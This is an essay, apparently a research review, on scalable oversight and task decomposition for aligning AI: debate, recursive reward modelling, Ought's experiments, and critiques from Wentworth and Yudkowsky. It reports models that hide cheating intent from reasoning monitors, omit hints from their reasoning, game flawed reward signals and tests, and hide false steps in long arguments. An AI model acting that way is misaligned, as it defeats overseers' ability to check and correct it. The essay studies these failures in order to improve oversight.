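The critic also invented bugs. A person working with it caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. That is decent evidence that a single layer of assistance helps with code. It is much weaker evidence for research plans or policy advice, where nobody can check a critic's plausible objection by running a program.

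### Superalignment and what followed

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Sutskever, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Gavin put that at roughly $100 million. Leike expected scalable oversight to contribute much to aligning a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, but he also counted on generalisation from easy tasks to hard ones, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and adversarial testing. He guessed that so little had come out on recursive methods because people had lost interest in toy tasks and in experiments with only human participants, and because language models had not yet been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques.

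The team was the one most committed to recursive oversight, but its best-known paper, from December 2023, was about the alternative that doesn't split tasks. That was a reasonable thing to study. According to Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, the researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2 and measured whether it outperformed its supervisor or copied the supervisor's mistakes.

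In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike, who went to Anthropic, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. The CriticGPT paper, which Leike co-wrote, came out in June. Nothing the team published took recursive reward modelling past that one layer of help, so OpenAI never publicly answered the plan's central question of whether judgements made with an assistant's help can train the next assistant, and so on upwards.

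Since then OpenAI has published plenty of safety research, much of it in the long documents that accompany its models, but Arb Research could find no alignment agenda from the company itself, only the personal views of one researcher, Boaz Barak. One of OpenAI's 2025 papers, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, is relevant to Ought's hope of supervising process. Baker and colleagues had one model read another's written reasoning and flag attempts to cheat on coding tasks, which worked well. But when they also trained the second model to avoid being flagged, it could learn to keep cheating and leave the intention out of its reasoning. They recommended reading the reasoning without training against it, at least for now. An overseer who follows that advice can use the reasoning steps to catch bad behaviour but not to train the model, which was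 the main purpose of process supervision.

### Anthropic's study of split questions

Anthropic instead tested whether decomposition could make a model's written reasoning more *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Language models often answer better if they write out their reasoning first, and an overseer might hope to check that reasoning when the answer itself is hard to check. But checking it is no use if the model reached its answer some other way.

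Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared three ways of getting a model to show its work:

- It reasons step by step in ordinary prose and then answers.
- It writes subquestions and answers them one after another in the same text, then gives a final answer.
- It writes subquestions, separate copies of the model answer each one without seeing the original question, and the model then answers from what they returned. This is the *factored* version.

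The questions came from four public sets. One of these, StrategyQA, has questions that take several unstated steps to answer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. That question splits into when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented. In the factored version, the copy of the model that dates the laptop doesn't see the question about Aristotle, so a conclusion the model has already reached can't bias its answer.

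To measure faithfulness, the researchers cut the model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same regardless, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. They also gave the model misleading cues, such as worked examples in which the right option was always A, and measured how much these biased its answers without being mentioned in the reasoning.

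Factored reasoning was the most faithful overall. It was less accurate than ordinary step-by-step reasoning but more accurate than answering with no reasoning. Splitting the question within one text came closer to the accuracy of ordinary reasoning but improved faithfulness less. Isolating each copy of the model makes its reasoning more faithful, but presumably also deprives it of useful context, much as the leaf tasks in the book project lacked the context of the dance.

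This is evidence that splitting short questions with known answers into a single level of subquestions can make a model's reasoning easier to trust. It doesn't show that the subanswers are right, or that the model chose good subquestions. Developers of later reasoning models instead moved towards very long reasoning in a single text. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and measured how often a model that used a hint mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%. Both models have since been superseded, but the problem the 2023 study set out to reduce was still there two years later.

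### Recursive oversight as an open problem

Anthropic's 2025 list of research directions comes closest to a current statement on decomposition, which it calls *recursive oversight*. Developers start with an imperfect reward signal R, such as whether human evaluators approve. They use R to train assistants, use the assistants to build a better signal R′, and repeat to get R″ and so on. This is the loop from the 2018 agenda, and Anthropic asks whether people can use it to get good oversight by starting from bad oversight.

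The list is clearer than the earlier proposals about what could go wrong. R* is the true quality of an answer, which nobody can measure directly. If R differs from R* only by random noise, a model can still learn roughly the right thing. But if the errors are systematic and the model is capable enough to predict R − R*, the amount by which its overseers will overrate an answer, it can raise its reward by producing answers they overrate. Anthropic compares this to a clever student with a less clever teacher, who learns to write what gets good marks even when he knows it is wrong. For recursive oversight to work, R′ has to be closer to R* than R was. But the assistants that help build R′ learned from R, and there is no guarantee that they will point out the errors they learned to exploit.

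Anthropic's researchers suggest studying this with artificial test cases, in which they know R* and deliberately build a flawed R. They also list two ways around the problem. Developers could train only on easy tasks with reliable labels and hope the model behaves equally well on hard ones, or they could look inside the model for signs of whether it believes what it says.

According to the post, its team would like to see progress in many of these directions but lacks the capacity to pursue them, so the post shouldn't be read as a description of Anthropic's own programme. Leike now runs a team there whose name suggests that he has continued his earlier work, but the name is weak evidence about what the team does, and weaker evidence about how Anthropic trains Claude.

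### Google DeepMind and amplified oversight

Recursive reward modelling began at DeepMind, and Leike later brought it to OpenAI. By 2022, DeepMind's best-known oversight work was on debate, led by Irving. Thomas and Eli found no single agenda that covered the work of DeepMind's alignment team, which also studied how models come to pursue the wrong goals.

Google DeepMind's broader plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), gives an important role to *amplified oversight*, which means using AI systems to help people judge what an AI system has done. Ideally, a person with this help would reach the same verdict as someone who understood all the reasons behind the output. The plan also includes training meant to make good behaviour hold up in unfamiliar situations, as well as monitoring and limits on access in case the model turns out misaligned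 anyway.

Debate, the leading example of amplified oversight, uses decomposition. One debater supports its answer with several subclaims. The opponent picks the one it thinks weakest, the first debater supports that with further subclaims, and so on until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to settle. If each claim rests on five others and the argument goes four levels deep, the full tree has 625 leaves. A factored evaluation would have to check all of them, but the judge in a debate checks only one. Debate therefore depends on an opponent that can find the bad branch, whereas factored evaluation only needs reliable leaf checkers.

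DeepMind's experiments so far have been modest. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weaker language models as stand-ins for human judges. Judges who watched a debate did better than judges who heard from only one adviser, who might have been arguing for the wrong answer. They also did clearly better than judges who had no help when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see, but the results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics. The study did not train models to debate, so its results are evidence about judging and provide little evidence about what happens once a model has learned to win.

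Another DeepMind project, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA; Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to what Ought wanted. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards every step for the eventual result, so a model can learn early moves that set up a later cheat. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful it looks to an overseer. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, but MONA removed that incentive because passing the tests later didn't add to the reward for writing them.

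MONA splits a task by time, and the overseer needs to understand each step well enough to judge it. It also has the drawback Christiano described, that the model cannot earn reward for a good plan if the overseer doesn't recognize it as good. As far as published work shows, MONA has been tested only in small research environments.

### Ought's turn to Elicit

Ought, which had about ten employees in 2022, was much smaller than the other three and the only one whose central idea was decomposition. It spent several years running experiments in which people worked through questions and arguments that had been split into parts, then turned to building Elicit, an assistant that helps researchers find and summarise papers. Ought hoped Elicit would improve the reasoning of people who work on AI safety and show developers that they could build useful products out of steps that people understand.

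Thomas and Eli included Eli's sceptical estimate of whether that second aim would succeed. Eli, who used to work at Ought, gave a 10% chance that process-based systems would be competitive with ordinary training for building very general AI. If they were, he gave a 3% chance that they would also be substantially better aligned, and if that held too, a 1% chance that Ought would build such a system or strongly influence whoever did. The product is 0.003%. He called the numbers off the cuff, so the product is too rough to rely on. But even if the first two conditions were nearly certain to hold, success would still depend on whether a ten-person non-profit could change how large companies train their models.

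In 2023 Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation (a business with a stated social purpose), and most of Ought's staff moved there and kept using decomposition. In *Factored Verification* (2023), Charlie George and Stuhlmüller split a summary of academic papers into individual claims and had a model check each one against the sources, much like the leaf checks in the school-start review. They estimated that the average GPT-4 summary contained 0.84 made-up claims, which fell to 0.46 when they showed the model the failed checks and asked it to correct itself. Models have changed a great deal since, so the figures are of historical interest only, but this is a clear case of decomposition being useful close to a real product, by making summaries more accurate. Elicit did not need it to train a model on work that people could not judge, which was the use Ought had originally set out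 to study.

### Default in which sense

However, Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there is no documented case of a frontier company using scalable oversight protocols in production. They make this claim in passing, in a paper mainly about testing whether staff understand their own AI-written research. Whether it is true also depends on what counts as a protocol.

If task decomposition is defined loosely enough to include AI-assisted evaluation, labs do appear to have used it in production. Since 2022 Anthropic has trained its models partly on another model's judgements of which answers better fit a written set of principles, which saves a great deal of human labelling. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was starting to give the people who label its training data help from critique-writing models like CriticGPT. If it did, it was also using assisted evaluation in production, but it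 has published little about how far the plan got.

The claim holds up on a stricter definition. Under that definition, a company must use task decomposition, debate or a chain of assistants to help people reliably judge work they could not judge unaided, and must show that people can do so. Training on a model's judgements does not qualify, because it saves people time without making them better able to judge. Nobody has published an account of training a commercial model through several layers of assisted human judgement.

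The companies seem to be dealing with the shortage of human attention in a simpler way, judging by what Bodkin and colleagues report about daily work there. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said Anthropic had reached a stage of AI adoption where automatic reviewers check the code and people step in only for exceptions. At OpenAI, the researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that colleagues were "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models carry out, and that he himself barely looked at raw code. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said staff had little choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first had produced.

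A second model that reviews the first one's code could be the start of assisted evaluation if it flagged the doubtful parts for a person to decide on. In these accounts, it mostly replaces the person. That may be fine for routine code, where tests catch many mistakes. But the argument for decomposition, from Christiano's induction onwards, depends on a human overseer whose judgement the models extend, so it doesn't apply to a chain of model reviewers with no person at the end.

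Christiano's remark was therefore a fair description of plans in 2023. OpenAI had publicly committed to recursive oversight, Ought had been built around decomposition, and DeepMind was pursuing it through debate, though the case for Anthropic was always weaker. The remark is still partly true of research if it covers debate, critiques and step-by-step approval as well as explicit trees of subtasks, which few people at these companies now publish on. The only public evidence that it describes how companies train and check the models they release is their use of critics and automatic reviewers. Companies could be doing more in private, since they have commercial reasons to keep training methods secret. But they also have reasons to advertise a safety method that works, and none of them has done so.

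## The case that hard problems do not split

One possible reason companies have done so little with decomposition is that people can't split most hard problems. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has argued this bluntly, though he called his argument an uncharitable statement of his intuitions and said his considered views were usually kinder. He accepts that some problems split well. An assembly line divides carmaking among workers who each know one operation, and competitive markets divide production among firms that may never deal with each other directly. But he expects that somewhere in the tree of subproblems an overseer will meet one that people can't split without losing a crucial consideration, and that one such subproblem is enough to ruin the answer.

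Suppose that aligning a powerful system involves 100 subproblems, and that people can split 99% of such subproblems. If the failures are independent, the chance that people can split all 100 is about 37%. If they can split only 95%, the chance falls to about 0.6%. So Wentworth can accept many examples of successful splitting without changing his mind.

His conclusion is too strong, though, because it assumes the overseer has no other way to deal with the part that doesn't split. She could give it to one person for a year, or let one model do it and judge the result as a whole. Decomposition fails permanently only when a part doesn't split and is also too hard for anyone to do or judge in one piece. Such parts are presumably far rarer, but they might include the hardest questions in alignment research.

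### The evidence from ordinary work

Wentworth draws his evidence mostly from offices. He compares iterated amplification to an infinite bureaucracy, in which everyone has a few minutes to think and passes the rest of the question down. Real bureaucracies often work badly even though, in his view, most of their staff are decent and trying to help. He blames the difficulty of coordinating people and designing the interfaces between their jobs.

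One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The lawyer who drafts it knows the law, but only the owner knows what he wants. Wentworth expects an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a better one. He says the same of a product designer who can program, compared with a designer and an engineer working together. Researchers set up a similar arrangement in *sandwiching*, which tests oversight on tasks where a model knows more than its overseers but experts can check the result afterwards. People have had centuries, and plenty of financial incentive, to solve the lawyer's version of this problem, and Wentworth sees no good general solution.

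One reader with long experience of design teams agreed, writing that ten people can design a better product than any one of them, but only because they keep explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the whole. For example, the best fix for a problem with a laser is sometimes a different algorithm, and only someone who knows about both lasers and algorithms will think of it. The reader expected a project to collapse if a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

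This is a good argument about designing things, but judging designs may be easier to divide. Once somebody has proposed the new algorithm, one reviewer can check whether it works with the existing laser and another can check what it costs, without either knowing how anyone thought of it. A reviewer would still need to understand the whole problem to notice a better design that nobody had proposed.

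Another commenter complained that the two sides could go on forever trading real-world examples for and against splitting. Wentworth replied that the working world offers far more evidence than any experiment, and much more cheaply. He also argued that failures count for more than successes, because the method needs the large majority of problems to split. He is right about that asymmetry, but he chose the examples himself, and he compares each team with an ideal expert who has both kinds of knowledge. Iterated amplification only needs the team to do somewhat better than one member alone, and an owner with a lawyer will usually get a better contract than an owner without one.

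The case also depends on how closely copies of a model resemble employees. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that identical copies should have less politics, and that developers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted the second point but thought that anyone relying on it should be testing such procedures on people now, and he knew of nobody doing so apart from Ought, in some of its work.

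They didn't settle the first point. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about alignment, argued that economic theories of inefficiency in firms and markets depend on people wanting different things. If everyone wants the same thing, most of the inefficiency disappears from the models, so a hierarchy of copies might avoid it too. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups where about 20 people broadly shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. Even if everybody is honest, it is hard to know which part of a project caused a failure, or how much work a request will create for a colleague.

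One commenter described a shared house whose members spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating rules about infection risk. They then switched to charging each other a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and most of the negotiation stopped. They had already trusted each other, but they hadn't known how much each activity was worth to the others. Copies of a model would face some of the same difficulty, but they would have an advantage that the office examples leave out. They read very quickly, and much of the effort of teamwork goes into catching up on what others have done.

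Wentworth also worried that the most persuasive answers would reach the top of the tree, whether or not they were true. Suppose a worker near the bottom ignores her question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the worker above passes it on, and so does the next. In a very large tree, many such messages compete and the most persuasive ones get through, even if nobody intends this. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic if the workers could run experiments to check their answers.

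### Understanding that none of the parts has

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked what happens to good intentions when no worker can see the whole task. MIRI published his objections to iterated amplification, interspersed with Christiano's replies.

Yudkowsky borrows the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who speaks only English and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The room as a whole can hold a conversation in Chinese, but the man doesn't understand a word. Searle used this to argue about whether machines understand, while Yudkowsky uses it to argue that the man has no influence over what the room says. If the room orders a meal, his taste in food makes no difference. Yudkowsky argues that a well-meaning worker, likewise, can apply her good intentions only to things she understands.

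He then describes workers who live for one day, start out knowing arithmetic, and are bright enough to learn algebra by evening. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing out the full table of them. He picked it because no everyday metaphor would let someone use it without knowing calculus. The workers could perhaps carry out, step by step, a program that understands calculus, but none of them could tell whether its results were being used for good or ill. So the system can do very advanced work only if the workers don't understand everything it does, and then their good intentions no longer control it.

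Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts do not guarantee a well-meaning whole. He thought a system goes wrong because something in it is optimising hard for results that people don't want. He hoped to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that make them more capable without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. He acknowledged that this might fail, and said that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about "the decomposability of cognitive work". He wanted to find simple tasks on which their predictions differed, and test them.

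They also disagreed about how far extra thinking can go. Yudkowsky imagined a network whose Go moves get a bit better when it runs for longer. He argued that training a second network to reach the first one's later conclusions directly would save time but would not improve play without limit, because nothing outside the system would show whether the moves were still getting better. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than a person who thinks for as long as she likes, but he believed that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

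Others have defended Christiano by pointing out that a person who thinks about a problem for decades also splits it, since she works on one subproblem at a time. She presumably differs from a chain of workers in what she remembers from one subproblem to the next. The chain could then do the same job if each worker could write down enough of what they had learned, briefly enough for the next to read. Whether they can do so depends a lot on the task.

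Yudkowsky also objected to the training step. A model that perfectly imitated a well-meaning person would share her good intentions, but he thought that only an extremely powerful and already dangerous system could imitate anyone that well. A less exact imitation may differ from her in ways nobody can detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He was counting on a smarter overseer who could see some of the weaker model's reasoning, and on ways of training models to avoid rare but terrible failures. He called both hard problems. Yudkowsky still thought Christiano's work deserved as much money as Christiano could use.

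Nate Soares, also of MIRI, raises an objection that would apply even if every problem split. He expects AI systems at some point to become much more capable across many new areas, and thinks the good behaviour trained into them will not carry over in the same way. He calls this the sharp left turn, and thinks most alignment plans assume it won't happen. He argues through dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers, and warns that he may be misrepresenting them. In one, an imaginary Eric Drexler proposes dividing AI into separate services that each help with part of a problem. Soares answers that either the services will be too limited to matter, or one of them will be generally intelligent enough to bring back the whole alignment problem.

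The same dilemma would apply to the copies in iterated amplification. The method's defenders reply that each model is only slightly more capable than the one that helps oversee it, but if Soares is right about the sudden jump, that gap would not stay small. Experiments on splitting can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how future systems will gain their abilities.

### Ten-minute programmers

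The closest experiment to Yudkowsky's one-day workers is one that Ben Goldhaber ran with Ought's help between September and November 2018. He recruited 103 volunteer programmers to solve puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that need both some insight and a working program. One puzzle asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player had ten minutes with the puzzle, a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. A second player, new to the work, then took over for ten minutes, and so on until somebody got the right answer. The players communicated only through the notes and the code.

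The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. Goldhaber's team expected one of these players working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes. The relay's result is poor, but it can't be fairly compared with that estimate because the turns were spread unevenly, only 25 of the puzzles had more than five players, and nobody timed people solving the same puzzles alone. The organisers concluded only that inexperienced players were probably less efficient in a relay.

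The individual puzzles are more informative. The longest chain had 41 players, almost seven hours of work, and failed at least partly because of one wrong line of code that no player found in their ten minutes. On another puzzle, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by about one part in a hundred million. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes that gave no clear next step. The same participant made the most progress when the notes asked for something specific. On a puzzle about prime numbers, for example, an earlier player had asked for a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which any programmer could write without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

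Wentworth heard from another participant that the notes were mostly useless, and that one person would usually end up ignoring them and solving the puzzle alone. According to the written account, though, players in one of the solved puzzles did quickly build on each other's work. Shah had predicted poor results before anyone played. He estimated that one hard puzzle would need about 1,500 people taking ten-minute turns, because explaining an idea takes so long. He later said he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns. The relay shows that ten minutes is too short for people to take over a half-finished mathematical program from strangers. It is weak evidence about longer turns, or about a tree in which each worker gets a separate question instead of everything that came before.

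### Ought's experiments on judging arguments

In 2019 Ought built software for trees of that kind, and it also switched from splitting the work to splitting the judging. In one design, a judge had to decide what the writer of a music review thought of the album, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other tried to make a wrong answer sound plausible. The judge could ask up to six follow-up questions, and each started a new round in which another judge chose between the experts' answers in the same way. Neither expert could misquote the review. More than 60 participants worked on these experiments, for a combined total of over 150 hours a week.

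The detailed results Ought published in January 2020 come from its simpler film-review experiment. Ought compared three versions, with 2,722 ratings in all. For each version, it chose the scoring rule afterwards to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

| What the judges rated | Correct verdicts | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
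|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim, with quotations for and against | 65% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Each step from quotations to subclaims to claim | 69% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Rejecting every claim would have scored about 50%. Quotations helped, but the extra layer of subclaims, the part that involved splitting, added only four points, which may have been due to chance. Some judges in the third version also had slightly more text to read. Under other scoring rules, the third version scored between 55% and 67%, because judges disagreed widely about how likely the same step was to hold.

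The conditions were also fairly favourable. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and the arguments for them, and were told to choose claims that suited a two-level tree. Even so, they sometimes chose ambiguous claims or made mistakes in the arguments.

Some of the errors show what a short quotation can't convey. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", and the quotations included those words, but he meant immature adults. Details scattered through the review made this clear, such as one character's college degree, but nobody could fit them within the 200-character limit. Another review praised a film by describing scene after scene in which strangers are rude to its heroine. The passage as a whole is admiring, but no single sentence shows much about the film's quality. Ought hoped larger trees would help with such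 cases, and planned to test deeper ones on much longer texts.

Those tests do not seem to have appeared. Evans (2020) announced the results on a forum for alignment researchers in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later asked there whether this was the last update, since the experiments did not seem very conclusive, and what the lack of further updates implied about the whole approach. Nobody replied, and Ought does not seem to have published a reason for stopping. Wentworth recalls Christiano saying in 2019 that he would go back to more foundational research if Ought's experiments failed. Christiano mostly had by 2022, though that doesn't show that these results were the reason.

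Ought continued this work with language models in place of people. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), its researchers split questions about scientific papers, such as which placebo a medical trial used, into steps for a model, then looked for the steps that went wrong and rewrote them. This made the answers more accurate, but the researchers already knew the right answers to the questions they used to find mistakes. For a question that nobody can answer, they would have to spot a bad step just by reading it.

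### Splitting a program so that people can repair it

The best result for decomposition comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*. They had GPT-4 write programs for hard contest problems, kept 30 problems on which its program failed, and asked people to repair the programs. Before people saw a program, a model could split it into functions, each with a description, without changing what the program did. People therefore received a finished program, divided up to make it easier to understand, and did not split the problem or the repair work themselves.

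Wen and colleagues wanted splits that actually help, so they defined the value of a split program A as

η(A) = ∫₀ᵀ eval(Aᵗ) dt

where Aᵗ is the program after a person has worked on it for time t, and eval is the share of tests it passes. A split gets a high value if people fix the program quickly and well. The team measured this for different splits of the same programs and asked the programmers what had helped or got in the way. They then gave GPT-4 five pairs of better and worse splits as examples, and had it criticise, rewrite and rank new ones.

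Eleven experts, six of them medallists in national or international contests, and 19 less skilled programmers worked for 177 hours in all. With the learned splits, the less skilled programmers fully repaired 63% of the programs, up from 30%, and the experts fully repaired 90%, up from 57%. The less skilled programmers with help therefore did about as well as the experts without it. They also took 12 minutes to reach a level of accuracy that had previously taken them 40. The splits helped very little on easy problems.

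Results from Wen and colleagues support the idea that judging work can split into parts even where producing it does not. When they asked GPT-4 to write its programs in split form from the start, it solved slightly fewer problems, 16.7% instead of 18.3%. The difference was only about two problems out of 120, so it is weak evidence, but the same kind of splitting clearly helped people repair programs.

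The study by Wen and colleagues doesn't support the stronger idea that judges can work without seeing the whole. Every participant had the full problem and the full program. In one case, the model had divided a program into a function that handles all the doors and another that handles one door. Participants saw immediately that the program treated each door separately, although the doors in the problem affect one another. A checker who saw only the function for a single door might have found nothing wrong with it. Participants could also run tests, which overseers of a research plan can't do. The study also didn't include programs with the subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

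### When the model is already better than the people

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a harder case for human oversight. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and more than 420 non-experts recruited online answered questions from nine public collections. The questions covered general knowledge, facts to look up, long texts, and possible deception in conversations or records. After the researchers set aside one collection that was too easy for the model, it got 68.9% of the test questions right. The majority answer from the people was right 49.9% of the time.

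Xu and colleagues tested whether people could still add anything. In one condition, the model took the questions on which its confidence was lowest and split each into subtasks, about nine on average. It answered each subtask with a confidence score, and a person also answered those where its confidence was below 80%. The model then combined the answers into a final answer. For the remaining questions, the researchers used the model's own answers.

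With splitting, overall accuracy rose by 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points (the paper gives both figures). It had risen by 0.4 without splitting, when the person's or the model's answer was chosen according to how confident each was. The study was far too small to tell effects of this size from zero. On the least certain questions, people and the model together did better than either alone in one analysis, but splitting the questions worked no better than asking people the whole question.

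The results varied a lot with the type of question. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, 18 on very difficult academic questions and 10 on questions that involved looking up facts. It didn't change on any of the three sets about deception, and it fell by almost 42 points on graduate-level science questions. There were only 122 of these uncertain questions across eight collections, about 15 in each, so each change depends on a few answers. Human judgement probably contributed little to the rise on long texts, since the model passed only 0.5% of those subtasks to people. The model more likely did better because it went through the question again in parts.

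The failure on deception is the most worrying result for oversight. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI system might have a hidden aim, the model produced subtasks about gardening. None of them covered whether the system was behaving suspiciously, so people never got to judge that. The problem was how the model split the question, and prompting it to keep the subtasks relevant to the original question might fix it. People weren't bad at the task itself, and on one of the three deception sets they did slightly better than the model when they saw the whole question.

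Across these experiments, splitting helped most when someone could state a subquestion without having solved the main problem, and could use the answer without knowing how anyone had reached it. The test for prime numbers meets both conditions, as do many questions of fact. Splitting helped much less when the answer depended on how the parts related to each other, as with the tone of a review or the motive behind a conversation.

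None of this tests Wentworth's general claim directly, because all the tasks were small and the researchers already knew the answers. The tasks may also have had good splits that the people and models failed to choose. The relay players had no training in how to divide a problem, and GPT-5-mini split every kind of question the same way. When Wen and colleagues showed people two splits of the same program and asked which would be more useful for repairing it, people chose correctly 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4, given five pairs of examples, chose correctly 78% of the time.

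## Whether errors can hide among correct-looking pieces

The people and models in those experiments split tasks badly by accident. A system could also split a question in a way that makes its own errors hard to find, and training may encourage this by rewarding the system more when nobody finds them. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports this problem in tests of debate where people served as both debaters and judges. Two debaters who knew physics defended opposite answers to a physics question, such as one about icebergs or a ball on a string, and a judge who knew little physics chose between them. The debaters narrowed their dispute to a single small claim, which the judge then settled.

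Barnes and Christiano changed the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from being evasive or ambiguous. They had no fix for what they called an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a false conclusion and only a few wrong steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so they know some step is wrong, but neither knows which.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater wants to deny that the number has factors, so he picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could always tell which, he could factor RSA-2048.

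### A false claim in 1,024 steps

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, which shows how quickly the error gets lost. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. She picks another statement, A, which both debaters think is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. The honest debater doesn't know whether A is true, so he can't tell which claim to attack. The dishonest debater can then split each claim in two in the same way, using new statements that are equally likely to be true or false. That gives four claims, exactly one of them false, and she can keep splitting for as long as she likes.

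| Rounds of splitting | Steps in the argument | Chance that a given step is false | Random checks for an even chance of finding the false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 512 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% | 524,288 |

Suppose a judge thinks a 1,024-step argument is equally likely to have one false step or none. She checks 100 steps at random and they all hold. That would happen 90% of the time even if the argument had a false step, so her confidence should rise only from 50% to about 53%. The honest debater can't help her much. He can say that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that one of them must be, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a true argument.

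If an argument is short enough, the judge can check every step, as the reviewer did with the 40 claims about school start times. If an argument would survive a few wrong steps, the judge can safely check only a sample, because the argument fails only if many steps are wrong, in which case the sample will probably include some of them. Errors can hide in long arguments that need every step to hold.

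Honest arguments can be large and hard to judge too. In the physics debates, some had about 30 parts when less than half of the argument tree had been written out. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident in a step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. An expert may know the answer from having solved many similar problems, but an argument that a layperson can follow may look nothing like the expert's reasons. The expert's experience then doesn't help much in finding the flaw in an opponent's argument.

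The evidence is still fairly thin. The debates covered a small set of physics problems, and nobody systematically showed the dishonest arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws. Barnes has since said that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also thought that models might be better than people at building the dishonest arguments.

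### Why it affects decomposition too

In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Barnes described iterated amplification and debate as two ways of handling the same tree of subtasks. In iterated amplification, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions the model can't answer. Suppose the overseer asks whether F is true and a copy of the model splits this into the two claims above. Other copies judge each claim plausible, and the overseer combines their answers into a wrong one. A split that led to the right answer might look the same to the overseer, who could only tell them apart by examining the whole tree, which the method was designed to avoid.

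Even an honest model could produce such a split by mistake. Recursive reward modelling has a similar weakness. If an assistant searches a long argument and finds no flaw, the person it is helping learns little unless the assistant would probably have found a flaw if there were one.

### Leike's reply

In 2023 Leike wrote that he didn't understand why this problem had changed so many people's minds. He had never seen a good reason to think that iterated amplification, debate or recursive reward modelling would scale indefinitely. He also didn't expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle for a while on some of the tasks he cared about most, such as alignment research. Christiano partly agreed. He thought the methods probably wouldn't scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, largely because of obfuscated arguments, but he saw little sign yet that such arguments mattered in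 practice for modestly superhuman systems.

This reply is reasonable if the work people need to supervise comes with arguments short enough for a model to go through step by step. The reply leaves open how long that will remain true, and models now produce much longer work than they did in 2023.

Leike asked whether a capable model could get harmful code past a motivated person helped by a similarly capable model trained to find problems. Researchers could test a version of this by training one model to defend wrong answers to questions that experts have settled, having an equally capable model look for the false step, and gradually lengthening the arguments. Leike would be right about the near term if the second model still found the false step in arguments as long as those in real research. If its success rate fell towards chance, obfuscation would already be a practical problem. The test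 would have to include correct arguments of the same length, because a checker that rejects everything would never miss an error.

Barnes would like such experiments to use well-trained judges and to require very high reliability rather than just a small but statistically significant improvement. A researcher working on new debate rules has said that most oversight experiments since 2020 were too weak to detect the problem.

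### Writing out the whole argument

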